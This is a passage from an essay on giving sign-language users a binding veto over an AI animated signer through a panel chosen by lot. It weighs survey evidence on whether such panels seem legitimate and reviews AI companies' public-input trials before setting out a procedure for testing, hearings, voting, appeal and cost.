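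That experiment's evidence is weaker than its overall conclusion suggests. On immigration, support was only about a third of a point higher among people whose opinion was most widely shared than among those whose opinion was least widely shared. On social benefits, the link between support and how widely an opinion was shared existed even among people who had not seen the figures, and seeing them weakened it.

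If people do support a panel more when they expect it to decide their way, a panel drawn from one group may get less support from outsiders than a panel drawn from the whole country. A hearing person can assume that a random sample of the country will roughly share her opinions, but she doesn't have the same reason to assume this of a panel of signers.

### Whether the draw itself persuades anyone

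Experiments have had mixed results on whether random selection earns trust, as supporters of sortition expect it to. In an American survey experiment, Jacobs and Kaufmann (*The right kind of participation?*, 2021) found that people saw a decision as more legitimate when a random panel had contributed to it than when citizens had no part in it, but no more legitimate than when citizens had volunteered. In Northern Ireland, Pow (*Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*) found no overall effect from changing how a panel's members were selected. Már and Gastil varied the description of a panel for 554 Californians and found that the words "randomly selected" did not increase trust. Mentioning that advocates from both sides had testified may have reduced it.

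Respondents in Germany and Finland did prefer random selection, but they were comparing several designs, which may have made the lottery more noticeable. A signer who hears about a single verdict on the news has no other design to compare it with and may not care how the panel's members were chosen. The case for the lottery may therefore have to rest on advantages other than public acceptance.

Resemblance does seem to matter to people. In March 2019, 49 residents of Northern Ireland spent a day in Belfast discussing whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland. The 1,018 people in the survey above read about this event and rated how much the participants were like them and shared their experiences and backgrounds. The participants scored 6.1 out of 10, while Northern Ireland's politicians scored 2.5.

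People who saw the members as "like me" were more willing to accept the outcome. Each extra point of similarity was associated with 0.57 points more acceptance, even after controlling for whether the respondent wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. This is a correlation, and liking the idea of a panel could also make people feel closer to its members. It still suggests that signers might accept a verdict from 40 ordinary signers more readily than one from an association's president.

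The same effect would work against the panel among hearing people. They would see 40 strangers who differ from them in the respect that defines the panel. The survey gives a hint of how they might react. Unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, rated the importance of including unionists on the panel at 8.7 out of 10, and of including nationalists, who want a united Ireland, at 7.8. Nationalists gave similarly high ratings to including unionists. People seem to want both their own side and the other side represented, and a panel of only signers would not give hearing people that.

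An unbalanced panel also loses acceptance quickly. In late 2022, 1,308 Irish residents read another set of invented decisions on basic income, all of which went against them. A panel that mirrored the population made the process seem considerably fairer. That gain roughly halved when people who disagreed with the respondent were overrepresented by five percentage points, and it disappeared when they were overrepresented by 20. A pool that is two-thirds opposed, drawn from an evenly split group, overrepresents opponents by 17 points. If the panel reflects that pool and signers find out, those who wanted the feature may think that using a panel made the process little or no fairer.

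### Minorities and the missing comparison

Már and Gastil found that people of color trusted mini-publics slightly more than white people did, and poorer people slightly more than richer ones. They had expected members of ethnic minorities to distrust mini-publics, because better-off white people might dominate them. Party mattered more, with Republicans the most skeptical. In Northern Ireland, Catholics, who were historically the smaller and excluded community, supported advisory assemblies about 0.75 points more than Protestants did, other things being equal. The two communities did not clearly differ in their willingness to accept the Belfast panel's outcome.

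These differences are modest, and they all concern panels drawn from the whole population. A person may welcome a general panel because it gives her community some seats, but think differently about a panel drawn only from her community that decides on its behalf. We also can't learn much about small groups from general surveys. Based on the census figure, an experiment the size of the Irish ones would include fewer than one signer on average.

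These studies compare random panels with parliaments, referendums, volunteers or no participation at all, but not with a group's leaders or an advocacy group. Signers might accept a decision by an association's officers more readily than a panel's because they already know the officers, or less readily because they never joined the association and feel no connection to them.

An experiment could settle this. Researchers would first ask signers, in sign language and in writing, whether they want the animated signer. They would then tell each person that the decision had gone against their preference, and randomly vary who had made it: a panel of 40 signers drawn by lot, the elected officers of a Deaf association, an advocacy group without a broad membership, or the company alone. Everyone would rate how fair the decision was and how willing they were to accept it. They could also add their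 name to a petition to overturn it, which takes more effort than giving a rating. A parallel experiment would put the same scenarios to hearing users.

The main obstacle would be the number of signers. Germann and colleagues found that a panel whose advice parliament followed raised acceptance by about 0.58 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 310 people for each decision-maker, or 1,240 in all. That is roughly one in 17 of the signers the census counted in England and Wales. Researchers would need fewer people if each judged several scenarios, as in the German experiment, and a larger group would be easier to study. In a group with its own elected government, such as a tribal nation with a council, they could also compare the panel with real leaders.

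### Two Irish referendums

Ireland has several times held referendums on questions that a random panel had already considered. The best-known case is abortion, which the constitution prohibited in almost all circumstances. A citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair studied the subject over five weekends. In April 2017, 87% of members voted against keeping the constitutional provision as it stood, and 64% favored allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the provision.

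The assembly and the electorate agreed, but this does not show that voters deferred to the assembly. Even before the assembly met, polls had found majorities for some kind of change. According to a voter survey cited by Germann and colleagues, about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly, and around half could identify its basic features, such as random selection. The third or so who had not heard of it cannot have knowingly followed its lead.

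In March 2024, voters rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of another assembly, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality. The assembly had recommended extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage and replacing a clause about women's life "within the home" with a duty on the state to support care. Nearly all the large parties backed the government's amendments, and polls a few weeks earlier had both ahead, but 67.7% voted against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment.

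The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community, but the amendment the government put to voters said only that the state would "strive" to support care that family members give one another. Someone who agreed with the assembly could therefore vote No because the amendment promised too little. Free Legal Advice Centres, a legal rights organization, recommended a No vote on care, and some disabled campaigners objected that the text treated their support as their relatives' job. Family Carers Ireland, which represents people who look after relatives, recommended a Yes.

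The wording explains less of the family result. The government followed the assembly's request to extend protection to unmarried families, but it chose the phrase "durable relationships" without defining it. Some voters disliked the uncertainty, while others wanted marriage to keep its special place. The result doesn't show how many voters held each view, so it is poor evidence that the public rejected the assembly itself.

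A plain veto would largely avoid this problem, because "do not launch the feature" leaves a company little to redraft. A panel that approves a feature on conditions would still face it. If signers agreed to the animated signer on condition that hospitals "keep" human interpreters, but the company's contract said hospitals would "strive to provide" them, they might reject the result and blame the panel. The final text should therefore require the panel's approval.

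A referendum measures agreement with a panel's proposal more than acceptance of its decision. Voters who endorse the proposal after a public campaign have made up their own minds. Those who lose have to accept the majority's decision, and if the Irish experiment is right, that is easier than accepting a panel's. Agreement can also fade. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia backed the electoral system that a citizens' assembly had designed, but the government had required 60%. When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, 39% supported it.

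### Three kinds of acceptance

The general public, the group's members and the blocked party would each have to accept a panel's veto in a different sense.

For the public, acceptance mostly means leaving the veto in place. Hearing users do not have to like a refusal, but if enough of them resent it, a government can repeal the law that grants the veto or a company can decline to renew the agreement. National surveys measure this kind of acceptance reasonably well, and they suggest that a panel with binding power would start with lukewarm support. The public may more readily accept a power that covers a single product and does not bind elected politicians, but nobody seems to have asked them.

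The claim that the panel speaks for signers depends most on whether signers accept its decisions. Hearing people could accept a veto that most signers reject, for instance because they would rarely notice a missing feature. The signers whose opinion counts most are those who wanted the feature and lost it. Signers also have to know that the panel exists. In Brussels, 336 people accepted an invitation to a panel on transport but did not get one of its 40 seats, and they did not follow its work afterwards. A few thousand invitation letters will not keep a group informed, so the panel would need to publish its reasons in sign language and in places where signers will see them.

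Opinion surveys are of little use for measuring whether the company accepts a panel's decision, because its acceptance is a matter of conduct. It may consider the panel unfair but obey because a contract or a regulator requires it to, or praise the panel and then look for a way around it. Governments with no obligation to follow a panel have often not done so. South Australia's premier responded to his jury's refusal by proposing a referendum, and the French government rejected 53% of its climate convention's proposals and weakened or otherwise modified another 37%, according to figures that Germann and colleagues quote. A better measure than a survey would be how quickly the company withdraws a blocked feature, and whether something similar reappears under another name.

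## Panels that have judged AI systems, and how a binding one would work

AI companies have asked many thousands of people how their systems should behave, but have treated the answers as advice. On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, the best-known trials all reach level 1, where the public informs a decision that someone else makes.

### Trials with one group at a time

Teenagers sat on some of the earliest juries about algorithms. In Britain, young people on the 5Rights youth juries of 2015 discussed what rights they should have online, and the university project UnBias later ran youth juries on the algorithms that choose what people see. Teenagers use online services heavily, but they cannot vote and have few leaders of their own. Their juries made recommendations that companies were free to ignore.

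A Google DeepMind study, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), came closer to a group panel judging a chatbot. Between December 2022 and March 2023, it brought together 44 Americans: 12 women, nine Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group met separately, in two online sessions of four to six people. A recruitment firm chose the participants without a lottery, looking for fluent English speakers who fitted each category and varying the groups by age, income and place of residence.

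Participants first rated several chatbot conversations from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained their ratings. They then met for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the discussions into a set of rules for chatbots, asked outside experts to review it, and compared it with three sets that developers had published.

The researchers also decided what participants saw. Specialists in hate speech against each group supplied themes, a language model generated hundreds of conversations on each theme, and the researchers picked ones that were neither harmless nor plainly toxic. Such borderline cases are good for finding out what people will accept, but a panel with a veto also needs to know how often a system goes wrong and how badly. The study covered only offensive speech. A panel of signers limited to that subject could object to an insulting sign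 but not to a hospital that stops booking interpreters.

### Trials with the general public

Anthropic went further in 2023 and trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted for. According to Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the model's answers were less biased in some areas than the standard version's. One of the public's principles was that answers should be accessible and flexible toward people with disabilities, so the majority had considered minorities. But signers could cite that principle on either side of their dispute over the animated signer, because it makes websites more accessible but may make hospital visits less so.

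Little of this became permanent. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts but not from the public. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that program, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support, though she campaigns for citizens' assemblies and so holds it to a high standard.

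OpenAI tried again in 2025, when about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each (*Collective alignment*, 2025). They did not discuss their choices with one another. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and an AI system drafted changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and dropped the rest. OpenAI admits it never checked the final proposals with the participants.

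A figure like 80% gives no information about signers, since a general sample of 1,000 people would probably include none. OpenAI still says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of feedback, but a larger sample of the general public would do little for signers unless the company recruited them separately.

Meta's forums have included much more discussion. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in its 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality. A later forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Democracy Technologies reported that they met online to discuss how chatbots should give advice and interact with people.

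Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum that used the same approach with six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The topic was AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The 503 participants came from representative samples of the United States and India. They read material vetted by academics and non-profits, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were wary of agents handling medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step.

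Participants also preferred agents that ask about a user's culture over ones that infer it from location or language. For the animated signer, that would mean asking which regional dialect someone uses instead of guessing from an address. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event "public consultation", and nothing obliged the six companies to act on the results. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

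Including several companies would matter even more for a veto. If a panel of signers could block only one company's animated signer, hospitals could buy a rival's, and the company that had agreed to the veto would lose business without protecting anyone. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* in October 2025, the Stanford lab also brought together 202 people from across the United States and an extra 52 from Colorado, whose AI law they were discussing.

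None of these trials combined a lottery, a single affected group and a binding veto, and neither did the juries in Mali, India and Uganda. American grand juries can refuse to indict, but courts draw them from everyone in a district. A binding panel of signers would therefore have to combine features of several existing bodies.

### Predicting a jury's votes

A company might prefer to predict what a panel would say, which is much faster than convening one. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for deciding whether online comments are toxic. Developers usually pay several people to label each comment and train a program on the majority's label. A program trained this way can score 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its score drops to 0.73 when the test also counts the people the majority outvoted.

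Jury learning instead trains a model to predict how each individual labeler would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men, split evenly among four ethnic groups. The program picks labelers who fit and predicts their ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the makeup that would reverse the result.

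Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the pool of labelers in a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

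That is accurate enough to sort millions of comments, which no human panel could read, but it is a poor basis for settling a 23 to 22 vote on a hospital's interpreters. The moderator also chooses who sits on the predicted jury, so this method makes the choice of group visible but leaves it with the platform.

Real people can also serve on digital juries, though users may not prefer them. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People saw the expert panels as more legitimate than the juries or the algorithm, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The experiment did not include a jury drawn from the people a post had attacked,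 which would more closely resemble a panel of signers.

### Simulated members

Newer systems simulate whole people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the researchers first had to find and interview real people, which is the hard part with signers.

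Simulations that start from a group label alone seem to do worse. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found that models answering as a member of a group often sounded like an outsider imagining that group, and that their answers varied less than real members' did. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But Landemore cites a recent Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and the models failed to reproduce much of the world's moral diversity.

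Better accuracy would remove only part of the objection. A panel exists to find out what signers think after they have tried the animated signer and questioned its makers, and a simulation based on earlier interviews can only estimate how the hearings would change their minds. Participants at a workshop described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* argued that assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds, so AI may help more by improving that process than by enlarging it. An essay by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticizes simulations that replace real participation.

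Simulated signers could still help the organizers prepare by suggesting questions that no witness has answered or showing which parts of a briefing are confusing. If a company wanted to count their votes, real signers could fairly ask who had given a model permission to refuse or consent for them. Lafont's complaint that nobody authorized the panel is stronger here, because a simulated member does not have to live with the result.

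### Designs with more power

The consent assemblies proposed by Kyi and colleagues are the closest design to a group panel with a veto. A regulator or a company would start one by submitting a written request describing the planned data use, the reasons for it and its likely effects. Regulators would ask about practices across an industry, and companies about their own. Kyi and colleagues suggest a data protection authority could oversee the assembly, perhaps with help from non-profits. The people affected could not call an assembly themselves, so signers would depend on a regulator to notice a company that never submitted a request.

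Marginalized groups could hold their own assemblies, and each assembly's decisions would apply to the people it represents. In one hypothetical case, women and racialized people meet separately to consider whether a start-up may train an image generator on photos that people uploaded years ago. The general assembly refuses permission.

Letting each group decide separately works for data, since a company can exclude one group's data and use everyone else's. It works less well when people share a service. If deafblind signers rejected an animated interpreter that other signers wanted, a hospital with money for only one system could not satisfy both. Kyi and colleagues would also let individuals opt out of a collective decision, but this would not help a signer who disagreed with a block, because the feature would not exist.

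Under the three-quarters threshold, an assembly that split 60 to 40 against a practice would recommend nothing, and the design does not specify whether the company could then go ahead. When technology or the law changes, a new assembly with different members would meet, so that the first one's views do not carry over. Kyi and colleagues had an outside expert check that their invented cases were realistic, but they have not tested an assembly.

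Sahoo and colleagues propose giving affected communities a veto over military and surveillance technology, limited to triggers defined in advance, such as surveillance of a marginalized group. The proposal includes appeals and protection from retaliation, and covers the transfer and use of research but not inquiry or publication. They use a simple model to illustrate why they want a veto. With six organizations in a chain and the paper's default settings, only about 13% of the responsibility for preventing harm is enforceable. A veto raises this to 100%, but only because the model assumes it does. They acknowledge that hostile interests could capture a real veto body.

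Other proposals give power to a panel drawn from everyone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the development of the most powerful systems. It compares the companies to hunters who would all rather catch a stag together but settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. Verification and a witness everyone trusts could remove that doubt. An article on Democracy Without Borders describes a related proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board with a citizens' assembly.

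A global assembly suits a danger that everyone shares, but it would do little for signers. The World Federation of the Deaf says it represents roughly 70 million deaf people. Even if all of them could sign, a fair assembly of 100 people would include fewer than one of them on average. A world assembly could decide how fast AI should advance, while a panel from the affected group could decide whether one feature should go into one country's hospitals.

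### Defining what signers may block

Suppose the company and a regulator agree to give signers a veto, and the company then applies to launch its animated signer. The agreement first has to define which behaviors need the panel's approval. A workable definition might cover any feature that produces signing or that the company sells as a substitute for a human interpreter. If the definition named only "the animated signer", the company could get around it by renaming the product. "Anything that affects Deaf people" would be too broad, since it would cover even a change in the size of the chat window. A registrar appointed by the regulator would decide doubtful cases within two weeks.

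Signers should also be able to start the process, which the consent assemblies do not allow. A petition with 200 names could require the registrar to consider a feature already in use. The threshold should be low enough that people outside the associations can reach it, though a low threshold also makes it easier for a rival company to organize a petition.

The panel should then vote on each use separately, because an all-or-nothing offer favors the company. If the panel votes separately on websites, train stations, hospitals and courts, its median member can allow the first two and block the others. The panel can still only block uses, but the result is close to what its median member wants. The company could threaten to withdraw the feature entirely, saying that websites alone would not pay for it, so members should see its cost estimates before they decide whether to believe the threat.

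### Testing before the hearings

An independent laboratory with Deaf linguists should test the version the company intends to release, because the company's own demonstration would show the animated signer at its best. In the simplest test, signers watch a message and explain what it meant. The laboratory would repeat the test with a human interpreter and with written English, because some patients now get only a written note. It would report the results separately for regional dialects and for people who learned to sign late.

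Detecting rare but dangerous mistakes takes many tests. Suppose the laboratory tries 300 hospital messages and finds no serious error. If one message in 100 went badly wrong, a clean result would still happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 messages. Even that rate may be too high, because if a consultation contains 50 messages and errors are independent, about one consultation in 20 would include a serious error at that rate.

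Members would also need to know how users discover a mistake. A patient who gets a garbled sentence can ask for it again, but one who gets a clear but wrong dose can't tell that it is wrong. The laboratory should count these two kinds of error separately. It could also use something like jury learning to predict which outputs particular kinds of signers would find offensive or hard to follow, and show those outputs to real signers.

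### From the first hearing to the vote

Forty-five members would meet for three consecutive days and a fourth about two weeks later. They would spend the first morning using the animated signer without a salesperson present. The company would then present its case, followed by the laboratory, a hospital manager, an interpreter, and patients who disagree with one another. The witnesses should include someone who has waited hours in an emergency department without an interpreter and someone harmed by a translation error. The organizer would follow the safeguards against capture that the earlier cases suggest.

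On the third day the panel would publish a draft verdict with reasons, in sign language and in English. The company, the associations and any other signer could reply, and members would return on the fourth day to consider the replies and vote in secret.

The voting rule could depend on how hard a harm would be to reverse. A majority of the panel could block less risky uses, while uses in medical consultations and courts would need approval from two thirds.

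| Use | Members for | Members against | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 37 | 8 | A majority can block | Allowed |
| Train stations | 30 | 15 | A majority can block | Allowed |
| Booking hospital appointments | 26 | 19 | A majority can block | Allowed |
| Medical consultations | 25 | 20 | Two thirds must permit | Blocked |
| Courts | 5 | 40 | Two thirds must permit | Blocked |

Consultations are the hard case because the rule blocked them even though most members wanted them. Patients without an interpreter would have good reason to object, so the agreement should set the rule for each kind of use before the first request. Otherwise, the company or the associations could in effect decide the result by choosing the rule afterward.

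The panel should publish separate reasons for each use and state what evidence might change its mind. For consultations, members might write that they would accept the animated signer if hospitals still had to offer a human interpreter.

### Appeal and review

An appeal should concern how the panel reached its decision, not whether the decision was wise, because judges who could overrule the panel whenever they disagreed with it would hold the veto. If, for example, the company showed that the organizer had let in people who do not sign, or an association showed that the company had hidden test results, a small tribunal or a court could order a new hearing before different members. Until then, a blocked feature would stay blocked, and the tribunal could suspend an approved one if the missing evidence concerned safety.

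Members also need protection after they vote. A member may work at a hospital that wanted to buy the system, or depend on an association that campaigned against it. Besides keeping votes secret, the agreement could forbid the company and its customers from punishing members, as Sahoo and colleagues propose for people who refuse to support military uses.

Every decision, including an approval, should expire after perhaps two years. A new panel would then look at what happened in hospitals that had used the system, in this country or elsewhere. It might find that interpreters had lost work, or that the animated signer was mostly used for appointments where no interpreter had been available. Before a decision expired, the company could return with a substantially different version, and signers could petition for a review if the feature caused serious harm.

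### Keeping up with new releases

DemocracyNext's *New Paper* counts over 1,000 mini-publics worldwide and concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. The procedure above might take about three months if the laboratory ran its tests while the organizer drew the panel.

| Weeks | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The registrar decides whether the feature needs approval and for which uses |
| 3–8 | The laboratory runs its tests, and the organizer draws and briefs the panel |
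| 9–10 | Members try the feature, hear witnesses and publish a draft verdict |
| 11–12 | The company and other signers reply, and members vote |
| 13 | The panel publishes its reasons |

Six weeks is far too short to recruit signers from scratch. The organizer would need a standing pool of perhaps 400 people, recruited once a year through the several routes that reach a group with no membership list. Drawing a balanced panel from that pool would take days. But lobbyists would have more time to identify people in the pool, so panelists should learn of their selection only shortly before the hearings.

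Three months is also a long time for a company that updates its models every few weeks. If every update needed a new panel, as a strict reading of Kyi and colleagues would require, the group could run out of willing people. Twelve panels of 45 a year would require 540 people. If 5% of the 21,635 signers in the census were willing to serve, that pool of about 1,080 would last two years without repeats.

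The panel could instead approve a range of behavior. It might allow animated signing on websites as long as serious errors stay below a stated rate in every dialect. The laboratory would rerun the tests for each update, and only a failed test or a new use would require another panel. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests a similar division for emergencies, in which an assembly sets limits in advance, officials act quickly within them, and an assembly can later review their actions. Approving a range depends on good tests. An update could pass them all and still make signing feel cold or childish, so users would need a way to report problems the tests missed.

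Delay also has some value. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* argues that deliberation may slow decisions just enough that people can accept them as legitimate. That argument is convincing for courts, where a wrong translation could send someone to prison, but weaker for a train station that now announces platform changes only by loudspeaker. The registrar could let the company start a small trial on websites or in stations while the panel prepares, as long as nobody cancels an interpreter because of it.

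A binding panel also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Launching the feature automatically when the panel runs late would reward the company for stalling, while blocking it indefinitely would reward opponents for stalling. The regulator could extend the deadline once and charge the cost to whoever caused the delay.

### Secret information

Panel members need to know what the animated signer does, how often it fails, what it will cost hospitals and whether sales contracts encourage hospitals to drop interpreters. They do not need the model's code, and most of what they do need is less sensitive than the company may claim. The company still will not want to show an unreleased product to 45 strangers, so members could promise to keep its details private until the launch or the verdict, whichever comes first.

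Someone independent still has to inspect what stays hidden. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a company-funded body to coordinate tests before release. She objects that the financial industry's self-regulator, which the companies took as their model, works only because a government agency oversees it. Landemore and Tang similarly doubt that evaluators can reassure a company's rivals if the company hires the evaluators and sets their thresholds. For the same reason, a regulator should assign the laboratory that tests the animated signer.

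The panel also needs a rule for claims it cannot check. If the company says its tests prove the system safe but will not let the laboratory see them, members should ignore the claim. This rule gives the company a reason to disclose good results. Bad results are harder to uncover, so the company should have to give the laboratory every test it has run on the feature and face a penalty if it leaves any out.

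### What it would cost

Members' fees would be a modest part of a binding panel's cost. Bergman and colleagues paid the 44 participants in STELA $75 an hour for about two hours each, or $6,600 in total. At that rate, 45 people working four seven-hour days would receive $94,500. A binding panel would also have to pay for the laboratory, finding signers, travel, Deaf facilitators, and interpreters for witnesses who do not sign. Testing 3,000 messages with several kinds of signer might well cost more than the hearings.

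A large AI company could afford this, but a start-up run by Deaf engineers might not. A fee that rises with a company's revenue would help. So would having panels judge a purpose instead of each company's product, as the assemblies proposed by Kyi and colleagues would usually do. One panel could decide whether any animated signer should be used in medical consultations and how accurate it would have to be. Each company would then pay only for tests of its own system. Members could not examine every product themselves, so the laboratory's choice of tests would matter more, and a later panel should be able to change them.
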